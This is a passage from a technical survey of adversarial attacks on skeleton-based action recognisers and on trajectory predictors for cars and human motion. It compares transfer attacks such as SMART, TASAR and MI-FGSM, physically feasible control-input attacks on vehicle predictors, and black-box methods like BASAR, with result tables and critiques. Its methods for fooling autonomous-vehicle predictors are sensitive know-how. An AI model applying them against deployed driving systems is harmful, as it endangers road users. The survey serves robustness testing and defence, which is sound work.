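| MS-G3D → 2s-AGCN | 1.76% | 1.79% | 2.03% | 2.07% |

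Momentum, which more than doubled transfer between two image classifiers, changed these figures by at most 0.29 percentage points. The second-order motion-informed gradient helped in all six pairs, but by less than one percentage point.

The failure comes partly from SMART stopping as soon as the surrogate's prediction changed, which left its examples only just across the surrogate's class boundary. A second model with a slightly different boundary could still classify them correctly. When Lu and colleagues ran SMART on js-AGCN for their no-box comparison, apparently for all 400 iterations, 35.23% of the examples fooled MS-G3D. Early stopping probably explains much of the gap, though they did not test one surrogate with and without it. A tester interested in transfer should let the attack continue after the surrogate's prediction changes.

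### Sharp loss surfaces

Even attacks run to completion still transfer less well than results on images might suggest. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that graph networks connect the joints in different ways and so learn very different internal features. For time series more broadly, *GENADA* links transfer to how closely the loss surfaces of the surrogate and target align, and recommends a surrogate with the same training data as the target and a similar architecture.

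In TASAR (ICLR 2025), the same group (Diao and colleagues) plotted a model's loss surface by changing its weights along two random directions. The surfaces of ST-GCN and CTR-GCN, two graph networks trained on NTU60, were much steeper than that of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on small photographs. CTR-GCN had a flatter surface than ST-GCN and was also the better surrogate.

A steep loss surface could hinder transfer. Suppose the target's loss has the same peak as the surrogate's, but shifted by 0.01 in some direction. An example at the surrogate's peak would still fool the target if the loss stays high within 0.05 of the peak, but not if it stays high only within 0.005.

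The plots are weaker evidence than this picture suggests, because they vary the weights while an attack varies the input. A flat plot means that small changes to a network's weights barely change its loss, but ST-GCN and CTR-GCN differ by much more than that. The heights of the plots also can't be compared directly with those for images, because random guessing gives a loss of 2.3 with the photographs' ten classes and 4.1 with the 60 classes of NTU60.

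In a supplementary measurement, Diao and colleagues did vary the input. They moved HDM05 clips in random directions and recorded how much the loss changed for an ordinary ST-GCN and for one that TASAR had smoothed. A budget of 0.01 on a 60-frame clip with 25 joints allows a total Euclidean change of about 0.67. At a distance of 0.6, the loss changed by 4.3 for the ordinary model and by 1.0 to 1.4 for the smoothed one. At 0.4 there was no clear difference. This shows that TASAR flattens the loss surface at roughly the distance the budget allows, but the measurement covers only one model and uses random directions, which an attack does not follow.

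### Small Bayesian layers on a frozen surrogate

TASAR smooths the surrogate by attacking many versions of it at once. It borrows the idea from Bayesian neural networks, which replace a single best set of weights with a distribution over all weights that fit the training data. Drawing samples from that distribution is expensive for a network with millions of weights. TASAR therefore freezes the trained surrogate f and appends a small two-layer network g:

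scores = f(x) + g(f(x))

The attack then proceeds in four steps:

1. Train three appended networks with a sampling method that adds noise to the training, so that they settle on different plausible weights.
2. Train them further so that the loss also stays low nearby. At each step, push the weights a distance of 0.001 in the direction that raises the loss most, and lower the loss there too.
3. For the attack, draw 20 noisy copies of each appended network, which makes 60 versions of the surrogate.
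4. Add up the input gradients of all 60 versions, combine them across frames with a TV-AR model fitted to the clean clip, and take a sign step. Repeat this step up to the iteration limit.

The appended layers add 0.012 million weights to MS-G3D's 12.78 million. An earlier Bayesian attack, BA, retrains the surrogate and needs 255.57 million weights. On ST-GCN, training the appended layers took 0.65 hours, while Bayesian retraining of the whole network took 5.7 hours.

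The appended layers take only the frozen network's class scores as input, so by the chain rule every version's input gradient is a weighted mix of the gradients of those scores. The layers can change which classes the attack pushes towards, but they cannot add features that the surrogate never learned. This may explain why, in TASAR, examples made on ST-GCN fooled SkateFormer, a transformer, 17.22% of the time with the appended layers, compared with 25.39% with the retrained Bayesian surrogate. The appended layers did better on three of the other four targets.

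For the combination across frames, TASAR uses the raw gradient g, the first-order gradient g′ and the second-order gradient g″, which Diao and colleagues call the position, velocity and acceleration gradients. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Since g′ and g″ already contain the raw gradient of the frame itself, the sum simplifies to

gₜ + 0.1(Aₜ₊₁ + Cₜ₊₁)gₜ₊₁ + 0.1(Dₜ₊₂ + Cₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₁)gₜ₊₂

for a single coordinate. For an object at constant speed, with A = 1, C = 2 and D = −1, this is gₜ + 0.3gₜ₊₁ + 0.3gₜ₊₂. Applied to the first gradient of the five-frame series, it gives 0.26, −0.07, 0.27, −0.17 and 0.1. The signs are those of the raw gradient, so the sign step produces the same sawtooth. With these weights, the motion model changes a coordinate's direction only where the next two frames clearly outweigh the frame itself.

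### Results on the benchmark

Diao and colleagues built a benchmark, RobustBenchHAR, to compare attacks under equal conditions. It includes seven recognisers (five graph networks and two transformers), ten attacks, three datasets and two defences. Each attack ran for 200 iterations with a budget of 0.01. The table gives the average success rate against all targets other than the surrogate. MIG is similar to MI-FGSM but uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input to the clip.

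| Dataset and surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | SMART | MIG | TASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU60, ST-GCN | 13.23% | 19.65% | 6.39% | 27.91% | 38.82% |
| NTU60, MS-G3D | 21.96% | 16.69% | 13.75% | 31.04% | 41.11% |
| NTU60, CTR-GCN | 24.68% | 31.32% | 9.85% | 37.38% | 46.44% |
| NTU60, STTFormer | 15.72% | 15.36% | 11.02% | 19.94% | 32.71% |
| NTU120, ST-GCN | 14.21% | 21.05% | 10.66% | 20.19% | 20.46% |
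| NTU120, MS-G3D | 20.83% | 18.26% | 20.51% | 29.48% | 39.65% |
| NTU120, CTR-GCN | 25.02% | 27.30% | 11.32% | 30.37% | 32.45% |
| NTU120, STTFormer | 19.00% | 23.53% | 13.51% | 22.55% | 32.45% |

TASAR's average over these eight rows, which exclude HDM05, is 35.5%, 23.4 points above SMART and 8.1 above MIG. With ST-GCN on NTU120, MI-FGSM's average was half a point higher than TASAR's, and against MS-G3D alone it reached 28.18% to TASAR's 19.37%. Many of the percentages fit a test set of 408 clips, where a rate of 20% has a standard error of about two points. The half-point difference therefore means little, but the nine-point difference on MS-G3D is harder to attribute to chance.

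The effect of momentum varies with the surrogate model and the dataset. With ST-GCN as the surrogate, momentum raised the average by more than six points on both datasets, and it also helped with CTR-GCN. With MS-G3D, it lowered the average by 5.3 points on NTU60 and 2.6 on NTU120. With STTFormer, one of the transformers, it made almost no difference on NTU60 but added 4.5 points on NTU120. A tester who tries only one surrogate could therefore misjudge whether momentum helps.

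Plain I-FGSM transferred better than SMART in all eight rows. SMART is also designed to keep the change inconspicuous, which seems to make it transfer less well even when both attacks run for the same number of iterations.

The margins also depend on how well the competing attacks were run. In PDBA, the 2024 predecessor of TASAR, MI-FGSM examples made on ST-GCN fooled four other graph networks 5.9% of the time on NTU60. In the TASAR benchmark, the average over the same four networks is 21.6%, although both papers state the same budget and number of iterations. SMART's figures for those networks are identical in the two papers, so the difference probably comes from how MI-FGSM was implemented.

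Attacks that aim for a specific wrong label still rarely transfer. On NTU60, TASAR's average success rates ranged from 6.8% to 9.3% depending on the surrogate, compared with 3.4% or less for MI-FGSM and about 2% or less for SMART.

Diao and colleagues also attacked recognisers defended by TRADES or BEAT. TRADES trains a model on adversarial examples while aiming to preserve its accuracy on clean ones. BEAT leaves a trained model intact and adds small Bayesian layers to it, much as TASAR does to its surrogate. TASAR succeeded against TRADES in 3% to 12% of cases on HDM05 and 10% to 20% on NTU60, and against BEAT in 20% to 60% of cases when the defended model differed from the surrogate. MI-FGSM did better than TASAR against the TRADES version of ST-GCN on NTU60 (16.05% against 12.50% with one surrogate, and 23.4% against 19.79% with the other), although Diao and colleagues describe TASAR as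 the strongest attack on defended models.

### What each part adds

TASAR's own test of the appended layers is hard to interpret because it is supposed to leave out the motion gradient, but its row for the standard settings repeats the full attack's main results. The PDBA paper reports separate figures for the attack with and without the motion gradient, so it is the better source on what each part contributes.

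With ST-GCN as the surrogate on NTU60, I-FGSM fooled the four other graph networks 5.1% of the time on average in the PDBA paper and 12.7% in the TASAR benchmark. Appending one network to the surrogate, without weight noise, raised the rate to 40.2%. Three appended networks gave 39.6%, and adding 20 noise samples to each gave about 42.4%. Five networks did no better than three. Nearly all of the gain from appending networks therefore came from the first one.

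This fits poorly with the idea behind the method, because a single appended network is not an average over many models. The network must help in some other way, perhaps by redirecting the attack towards other classes. Neither paper reports a test of one small appended network with ordinary training and no Bayesian sampling, which would show whether the sampling matters. A result on NTU120 also fits poorly with the view that a flatter surface always helps. When Diao and colleagues increased the push on the weights from 0.001 to 0.01, transfer from ST-GCN to MS-G3D fell from 19.37% to 13.10%, although the surrogate's accuracy rose slightly. Larger pushes did not restore the transfer rate.

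The motion gradient adds less than the layers do. Diao and colleagues tested PDBA with and without the gradient on three datasets. The table averages their results over the four other graph networks.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Without motion gradient | With motion gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | ST-GCN | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| HDM05 | MS-G3D | 35.2% | 37.9% |
| NTU60 | ST-GCN | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| NTU60 | MS-G3D | 39.0% | 41.4% |
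| NTU120 | ST-GCN | 20.5% | 18.0% |
| NTU120 | MS-G3D | 32.1% | 35.7% |

Adding the motion gradient raised transfer rates by an average of 2.5 points. Four of the 24 rates fell, though Diao and colleagues call the improvement consistent. One dropped sharply, from 24.46% to 14.48%, when examples made on ST-GCN for NTU120 were tested on MS-G3D. MI-FGSM also beat TASAR by its widest margin on this pair of models and this dataset. A tester could run the attack with and without the motion gradient and keep the better result.

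The motion gradient was also unreliable without the appended layers. The PDBA paper includes a version of Lu and colleagues' attack that transferred worse than I-FGSM in four of six combinations of surrogate and dataset. This version also fooled the surrogate less often, in as few as 62.5% of cases on NTU120, where I-FGSM always succeeded. These results would be expected if the truncated formula sometimes gives a direction that lowers the loss. TASAR's small weights on the later frames make such reversals less likely.

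Some of PDBA's lead over BA, which retrains the surrogate, also comes from the motion gradient. With MS-G3D as the surrogate, BA averaged 36.3% on HDM05, 36.2% on NTU60 and 37.5% on NTU120. Without its motion gradient, PDBA beat BA only on NTU60. The main advantage of the appended layers is therefore that they take less computation than retraining.

### Two explanations of one gradient

Lu and colleagues argue that the motion-informed gradient works because it keeps examples closer to the motion manifold, and the PDBA paper gives the same explanation. In the TASAR paper, the group kept the formula but explained its effect differently. Recognisers learn features that span joints and frames, and an attack that accounts for motion is meant to disrupt the coherence of those features. Since most recognisers rely on such features, an attack that works on one should also work on others.

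If the first explanation is right, the examples closest to natural motion should transfer best, but a test from June 2026 does not show this pattern. Chang and colleagues attacked each of four recognisers trained on 100STYLE, a clean motion capture dataset, using the other three in turn as the surrogate. All four had a defence called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. Chang and colleagues measured naturalness by comparing the accelerations of altered and clean motions using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower means more alike.

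| Attack | Transfer | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 41.76% | 202.67 |
| I-FGSM | 41.67% | 221.27 |
| MI-FGSM | 44.71% | 226.81 |
| TASAR | 45.70% | 171.80 |
| MIG | 64.88% | 295.32 |

TASAR was the most natural of these attacks, but it beat MI-FGSM on transfer by only one point, compared with almost 14 in its own benchmark. MIG transferred best by far but was the least natural, and it distorted bone lengths about ten times as much as TASAR. Chang and colleagues report a budget of 2,000 iterations but no limit on the size of a change, so MIG may have succeeded by changing the motions more. Their own attack, which uses a learned model of natural motion and no surrogate, was more natural and more successful than all five. Naturalness and transfer can therefore occur together, but the results for the five gradient attacks don't suggest that one causes the other.

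The second explanation also lacks a direct test. Diao and colleagues report how often the targets' labels changed, but not how much their internal features did.

A simpler possibility is that any sum over several gradients helps, because it averages out peculiarities of a single model or input. MIG's integrated gradients are such an average. Results from forecasting also fit this explanation. Su and colleagues passed adversarial series between four forecasting models. On electricity consumption, I-FGSM raised the mean squared error of the other models by 3.72% and MI-FGSM by 4.14%. When they kept the momentum and summed each reading's gradient over all the input windows that contain it, the rise was 7.99%, without any model of the dynamics. The comparison favours the summed version, because the other attacks picked one perturbation at random when overlapping windows conflicted.

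Three experiments could separate these explanations. The first would replace the fitted TV-AR coefficients with those of an unrelated clip. If transfer improves just as much, the improvement comes from the summing rather than the dynamics. The second would target a recogniser that classifies each frame separately and combines the votes. Since this recogniser has no features that span several frames, an attack that works by disrupting such features should gain nothing, while one that works by staying close to natural motion should still gain. The third would hold the size of the perturbation fixed and record each clip's distance from a learned motion manifold and the change in the target's internal features. The explanation whose measure better predicts which clips transfer would have more support.

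## Perturbing control inputs so that a trajectory stays physically possible

Most of the attacks described so far perturb each position and use a limit, a penalty or a weighted gradient to keep the sequence plausible. For vehicles, a more direct method is to perturb the control inputs that determine the car's positions, such as acceleration, braking and steering. The attack runs the perturbed inputs through a dynamics model and passes the resulting path to the predictor.

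### From positions to controls and back

Schumann and colleagues describe a car by its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. The controls are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is the inverse of the turning radius, so a curvature of 0.2 per metre means a circle with a radius of 5 m. Each time step of length Δt updates the car's state as follows:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt

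x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)·cos θ(t+1)·Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1)·sin θ(t+1)·Δt

Many datasets contain only positions, so the attack first has to recover the controls. The distance between two successive positions, divided by Δt, gives the speed, and the direction from one to the other gives the heading. The controls are then

a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t))/Δt

κ(t) = (θ(t+1) − θ(t))/(v(t)Δt)

Schumann and colleagues assume that speed and heading stay constant over the first two steps, because no earlier position exists before the first. They treat reversing as a change in the sign of the speed, because the formula would otherwise give an impossibly tight turn. A stationary car needs separate treatment, because calculating its curvature would require dividing by zero.

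The accuracy of the recovered controls depends on the recording. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 1 cm in one position changes the acceleration by up to 2 m/s². This is as much as Schumann and colleagues allow the attack itself to add, so they smoothed the recordings first. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) had earlier introduced the idea of perturbing controls in this field. Its dataset, nuScenes, has only two positions per second, too few for a good estimate of acceleration. AdvDO therefore draws straight lines between the recorded positions, computes the controls for many points along them, and adjusts these controls until the path is drivable and still passes close to the recorded positions. The attack starts from this denser path.

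### A drift instead of a jump

Suppose that an attack adds 0.2 m/s² to a car's acceleration for four steps of 0.5 seconds on a straight road:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added speed (m/s) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Shift in position (m) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The car gradually pulls ahead of its recorded path. Noise alternating between +0.5 and −0.5 m would produce the same maximum shift but change the acceleration by up to 8 m/s², 40 times as much. AdvDO updates each position using the speed at the start of the step, so its drift would begin one step later.

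To choose the controls, the attack needs to know how each of them affects the loss. Backpropagation through the predictor gives the raw gradient for each position, and the chain rule carries it back through the vehicle equations. On a straight road, extra acceleration at step s moves the position at a later step t by (t − s)Δt² per unit, so

∂L/∂a(s) = Σ (t − s)Δt² · ∂L/∂x(t), summed over all t > s

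This is the backward recursion for linear dynamics, with the vehicle equations in place of fitted coefficients. If the raw gradients for the four positions are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the gradients for the four accelerations are 0.025, −0.025, −0.025 and −0.05. A sign step of 0.2 m/s² raises the first acceleration and lowers the other three, which shifts the positions by 0.05, 0.05, 0 and −0.10 m and raises the linearised loss by 0.025. A sign step of 0.10 m applied directly to the positions would raise the linearised loss by 0.08, but would change the acceleration by up to 1.6 m/s².

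The control step is therefore weaker, but it can't lower the linearised loss.

The weights for curvature also include a factor of the speed squared. At 10 m/s, a unit of curvature moves the car sideways 100 times as far as a unit of acceleration moves it forwards, so a tester should rescale the two controls or give them separate step sizes.

A fixed limit on curvature is hard to justify because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed. Schumann and colleagues allow changes of 0.05 per metre. At 5 m/s this adds a sideways acceleration of 1.25 m/s², but at 50 km/h it adds 9.6 m/s², about as much as tyres can provide on a dry road. The equations don't model tyre grip, so they allow such a turn. They also allow a switch from 2 m/s² of added braking to 2 m/s² of added acceleration within a tenth of a second. Perturbing the controls rules out jumps in position, but the tester still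 has to choose limits that suit the vehicle and its speed.

Position still needs a limit. In the 12-position histories that Schumann and colleagues used, an extra 2 m/s² of acceleration throughout would move the car 1.32 m forwards, more than the 0.9 m they allow. They add a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d) for a shift of d metres, which grows without bound as d approaches 0.9, and they halve the step size whenever a step would cross the limit. The distance d can be measured from the recorded position at the same moment or from the nearest point on the recorded path. The second option lets the car reach points on the path early or late, much as time warping does.

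### Checking the physics afterwards

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method, which later papers call the search attack. The attack perturbs positions with PGD, then checks that speed, acceleration and jerk each lie within three standard deviations of their mean in the dataset. No position may move by more than 1 m. If the path breaks a limit, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies all of them.

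Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, the search attack raised the average displacement error by 167%. A version that only queried the model did about as well as one that used gradients, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of coordinates and the tight limits. *DTP-Attack* (2026) also works without gradients.

Limits taken from a dataset are only as realistic as its most extreme values. Cao and colleagues point out that accelerations in nuScenes exceed 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². A path can also stay within the limits and still be atypical. Zhang and colleagues found that cars on their altered paths changed acceleration unusually often. A simple threshold on the variance of acceleration detected 88% of the altered paths, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones.

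Cao and colleagues compared AdvDO with the search attack and with a corrected version of the search attack that uses real vehicle limits and restricts curvature. The table gives the average error in metres for two predictors that also receive a map, AgentFormer and Trajectron++. AgentFormer is a transformer, and Trajectron++ combines recurrent and graph networks.

| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | Paths that break the curvature limit |
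|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0% |
| Search | 2.34 | 2.53 | 10–12% |
| Search, corrected | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0% |
| AdvDO, final state fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 | 0% |
| AdvDO, initial state fixed | 3.39 | 3.20 | 0% |

With realistic limits, the search attack had almost no effect. The rescaling probably contributes, because one frame that breaks a limit shrinks the perturbation in every other frame. AdvDO stays within the limits throughout its search, and when it could change the car's final state, it was stronger than even the uncorrected search attack. Five people with driving licences judged that only 4.4% of 50 AdvDO paths broke traffic rules, though obeying the rules is a weaker requirement than looking like the original drive.

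*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) first searches for the most damaging positions within 1 m of the recorded ones, whether or not a car could drive through them. A simulated car then follows these positions, steering towards a point ahead that is farther away at higher speeds. A limit on how fast the curvature may change keeps the steering smooth. The car finishes at the first position of the real future, so the altered past connects to it.

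SA-Attack increased the average error by 120% across five combinations of predictor and dataset. None of its paths required an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², whereas about 10% of the search attack's paths required more than 6 m/s². However, the simulated car apparently drives at the original car's average speed, since Yin and colleagues use this speed as an input and sample the finished path at equal intervals. If the real car was braking, the altered history could hide the braking, which the predictor needs to know about. A tester could rebuild the unaltered path in the same way and measure how much error the rebuilding alone causes.

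### When the recorded future no longer fits

Yin and colleagues object that AdvDO's paths drift away from the original and no longer connect smoothly to the real future. In the drift example, the car is 0.5 m ahead of its recorded position and 0.4 m/s too fast after four steps. The attack never added more than 0.2 m/s², but to reach the next recorded position on time, the car would have to brake by an extra 2.8 m/s² and then accelerate by an extra 2 m/s² to regain its recorded speed.

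Schumann and colleagues' objection about the car that can no longer make its left turn applies here too. If the car can no longer reach its recorded future, the test counts a correct prediction as an error. The larger the change in the car's final state, the larger this false error can be.

In AdvDO, holding the car's current state fixed removed about three quarters of the error that the attack added for AgentFormer and just over half for Trajectron++. Cao and colleagues conclude that predictors depend heavily on the current state. But they should depend on it, because a car that really is further ahead or moving faster will end up somewhere else. The difference in error between attacks with and without the fixed state therefore reflects both weaknesses of the model and legitimate changes in its prediction.

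Fixing the final state also greatly limits how far an attack can shift the trajectory. If the attack adds 0.2 m/s² to the car's acceleration for one step, subtracts the same amount for two and adds it again for one, the car returns to its recorded position and speed. The largest shift along the way is 0.05 m, a tenth of the drift in the original example.

Schumann and colleagues use a looser constraint. They perturb both past and future controls and require the altered future to stay within 0.9 m of the recorded path, which guarantees that the car can still perform its original manoeuvre after the attack. The search attack described by Zhang and colleagues already addresses part of the problem by including three recorded positions on either side of the altered section in its checks, but its limits on acceleration are loose.

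The future constraint ignores timing, but the error compares predicted and recorded positions at the same moment, which can still produce false error. A car that has slowed slightly may complete the same turn later than in the recording, and a predictor that correctly expects this delay is counted as wrong. Also reporting the error against the altered future would show how much this matters.

### What feasibility costs the attack

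Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ on the simulator recordings of left turns. The table gives averages over all turns. The limit on past positions compares positions at the same moments. In the last row, the attack's goal is the error at the final predicted step.

| Attack | Average error | Acceleration in the altered past | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
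| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Search attack | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Controls, past only | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Controls, future constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |
| Controls, future constrained, final error as goal | 0.581 m | 1.1 m/s² | 0.46 m |

The position attack produced average accelerations of more than five times gravity and turns with a radius of less than 5 cm. Perturbing the controls reduced the average error by three quarters, even though the largest shift in position was slightly greater, so smaller shifts don't explain the reduction. Also constraining the future trajectory reduced the remaining error by three quarters.

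The 0.250 m figure underestimates the worst case. Under the same constraints, an attack optimized for a large error at the final step found paths with an average error of 0.581 m. The attack optimized for a large average error should have done at least as well, so it must have stopped well short of the best solution. Even 0.581 m is only about a seventh of the error that the position attack achieved without requiring a drivable past and future. A tester should try several objectives before concluding that feasible attacks are weak.

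Cao and colleagues found control attacks stronger than the search attack, while Schumann and colleagues found them much weaker. The difference is probably due in part to how often positions were recorded. Positions are 0.5 seconds apart in nuScenes and 0.1 seconds apart in the simulator data, where the same jagged shift implies 25 times the acceleration. A position attack on densely sampled data can therefore exceed a car's physical limits by much more. Schumann and colleagues also acknowledge that the search attack was barely restricted on the simulator data because these data include collisions with extreme accelerations.

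Feasible attacks don't always have small effects either. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of attack on two predictors and two datasets. L-GAP is the simulator dataset, and rounD contains drone recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives the average error in metres, without any defence, for three limits on how far the attack could shift positions.

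| Dataset and predictor | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| rounD, ADAPT | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On rounD, a shift of at most 0.25 m multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raised ADAPT's by only 22%. Trajectron++'s error was then 20 times as large as the permitted shift, which is hard to explain by a legitimate change in the car's future. Trajectron++ was also far more accurate than ADAPT on clean roundabout data, so a developer who compared only clean errors would have chosen the model more vulnerable to the attack.

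The 2025 paper's results on missed collisions need more caution. When Schumann and colleagues attacked the controls with this goal, 72% of the altered futures ended in a collision while the predictions stayed close to the original, harmless path. But the largest shift in the past averaged only 7 cm, and these tests did not limit how far the future could depart from the recorded path. The predictor received almost the same input and gave almost the same prediction, but the car then moved differently. No predictor could reliably foresee a manoeuvre from such a small change in the past, so the 72% reflects the uncertainty of the next 1.2 seconds more than the robustness of Trajectron++.

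### Predicting the movement of a body

A car is a convenient case because two controls generate its whole path. A body has muscles acting on many joints, and recordings of joint positions don't include the forces. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore perturbs joint positions directly and uses penalties like SMART's. The attack runs PGD with sign steps to increase the distance between predicted and real joints, and subtracts penalties for changes in velocity, acceleration and bone length. It scales the perturbation budget to the size of the recorded body. As printed, the bone penalty compares only the total length of all bones, so a longer forearm could offset a shorter shin. A reimplementation should compare each bone separately.

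In tests on Human3.6M, a motion capture dataset, the smallest budget was about 3 mm per coordinate. The table shows how much the penalties weaken the attack on LTD, a graph network. The error is the average distance in millimetres between predicted and real joint positions 400 milliseconds ahead, and the last two columns give average changes in the input.

| Penalties | Error | Change in acceleration | Change in bone length |
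|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.0 | – | – |
| None | 212.6 | 8.86 | 2.67 |
| Velocity and acceleration | 175.6 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| Bone length | 177.1 | 4.41 | 1.08 |
| Both | 156.8 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Together, the penalties reduced the change in acceleration by 88% but the added error by only 37%, a much better trade-off than for the simulated car. However, penalties are a weaker constraint than a dynamics model because they don't guarantee that a person could perform the altered motion.

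The last input frame had a disproportionate influence. When Duan and colleagues altered only that frame out of ten, LTD's error at 400 milliseconds rose from 62 to 104, while altering the first three frames raised it to only 65. At 25 frames per second, moving a hand forwards by 3 mm in the last frame adds 75 mm per second to its apparent speed, so a predictor that continued this movement would place the hand about 3 cm too far forwards after 400 milliseconds. The last frame also has to connect to the real future motion, and Duan and colleagues warn that a large budget can break this connection. Yin and colleagues found the same problem with cars.

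Duan and colleagues found the altered poses hard to tell from the originals in still frames, but when they animated the sequences, the body appeared to shake, even with the penalties. If the table's accelerations are in millimetres per frame squared, as the size of the budget suggests, the remaining change in acceleration is about 0.7 m/s² per joint, which is 40% of the peak acceleration in the reach for a cup. The group reports the shaking as its own impression and did not test it with viewers, but it is a good reason to judge altered motions as animations.

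## Searching among motions that a learned model finds natural

When no control inputs are available, as with whole-body motion, an attack on an action recogniser can use a model of which motions are natural and search among them for ones that the recogniser misclassifies. Early attacks used either a network that scored single poses or a set of anatomical rules. In June 2026, Chang and colleagues presented an attack that uses a generative model of whole clips. Such attacks leave fewer visible traces but make it harder to tell whether the recogniser is wrong or the action itself has changed.

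### A critic for single poses

Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, introduced CIASA, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues later compared with SMART. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and a second, the critic, learns to tell them from real data. In CIASA the attack takes the place of the first network. It minimises

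L = (loss for the chosen wrong label) + 10·(smoothness loss + critic loss)

The critic receives the angles between the main bones in a single frame and estimates the probability that the pose comes from a real recording. It keeps training during the attack, on the altered poses and on unrelated real ones. After each step, CIASA clips the change to each joint to its budget and then restores the original bone lengths, working outwards from the centre of the body. Restoring a bone's length moves all the joints beyond it, so a hand or foot can exceed its budget again.

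The target was always the class to which the recogniser assigned the lowest probability. CIASA reached this target against ST-GCN on NTU60 in 89.4% of cases with a budget of 0.004 and in 99.8% with a budget of 0.012. Liu and colleagues equate 0.02 with 5% of the average skeleton's height, so 0.012 corresponds to about 5 cm on a person 1.7 m tall.

The critic receives one frame at a time, so shuffling a clip's frames would not change its scores. Only the smoothness loss connects the frames, by penalising acceleration. As printed, it sums positive and negative accelerations, which cancel to leave only the difference between the last and first velocities. A sawtooth motion in between adds no penalty, so a reimplementation has to square the accelerations. Even then, the loss dampens vigorous movements, a problem that SMART's penalty avoids.

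The printed algorithm also has the attack and the critic minimise the same loss. If D is the critic's score for an altered pose, from 0 (altered) to 1 (real), this loss contains (D − 1)² + D², which is smallest at D = 0.5. The attack would then be pushed towards poses that score 0.5 instead of poses that score as real. Updating the two separately, with D² dropped from the attack's loss, avoids this. In the viewer tests of Wang and colleagues, adding the critic gave no visible advantage over SMART.

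### Walking along the decision boundary

BASAR needs neither gradients nor a surrogate, only the recogniser's final label. Unlike I-FGSM, it starts from a motion that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the clean one:

1. Pick a random motion from another class and move it towards the clean motion as far as the label stays wrong.
2. Explore sideways. Add a random change at right angles to the direction of the clean motion, leaving the spine alone, and keep it if the label is still wrong. This helps the search get around bends in the class boundary.
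3. Probe forwards. Replace the current motion x′ with x′ + β(x − x′), where x is the clean motion. If the label becomes correct, reduce β and try again.
4. From time to time, project the result onto the motion manifold. Find a nearby motion that has the original bone lengths, keeps every joint within its anatomical limits and has angular accelerations close to those of the clean motion. If the recogniser labels this motion correctly, move only part of the way towards it.
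5. Repeat until the motion is close enough to the clean one or the iterations run out.

Step 2 tries five random changes at a time. If fewer than 40% of them keep the wrong label, BASAR makes the changes 10% smaller, and if more than 60% do, it makes them 10% larger. Because projection is slow, BASAR projects only every 100 iterations on HDM05 and every 250 on NTU60.

*BASAR* reports a 100% success rate against every recogniser, but the procedure guarantees this, because it starts from a motion that the recogniser mislabels and never accepts one that it labels correctly. The informative results are how close the altered motion gets to the clean one, how natural it is and how many queries the attack takes. The table gives these results for HDM05 when any wrong label counts as a success, with average distances in the scale of the data. The last column comes from a test in which viewers chose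 between the original label and the recogniser's new one.

| Recogniser | Queries | Distance from clean motion | On the manifold | Viewers chose the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 3,636 | 0.13 | 99.55% | 88.13% |
| MS-G3D | 3,722 | 0.76 | 0.13% | 83.33% |
| SGN | 974 | 11.53 | 60.52% | 67.47% |

The query counts come from the extended study, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*. On NTU60 they rose to 7,337 for ST-GCN and 14,640 for MS-G3D, and to 15,724 and 23,227 when the attack aimed for a specific wrong label. One adversarial example took between 4 and 30 minutes. SGN's count is low because the search against it stalls early, while the motion is still almost 90 times as far from the clean one as with ST-GCN, so the low count is not a sign of weakness.

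### On and off the manifold

Both BASAR papers conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are common in skeletal motion. On HDM05, how common they are depends on the recogniser. For two newer graph networks in the extended study, 93.2% of adversarial examples were on the manifold for FR-Head and 45.0% for CTR-GCN. On NTU60, SGN had the highest share, 28.95%, and three of the five recognisers were below 5%. These results refute the idea that all adversarial motions are unnatural, but a tester can't assume that natural ones are easy to find for a given model.

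The near-zero share for MS-G3D may come from the projection step. MS-G3D takes bones as an explicit input, so correcting the bones may also restore the correct classification. BASAR then moves only part of the way towards the projected motion, and mixing two poses generally changes bone lengths. Bone lengths in these examples were still off by 1.8% on average.

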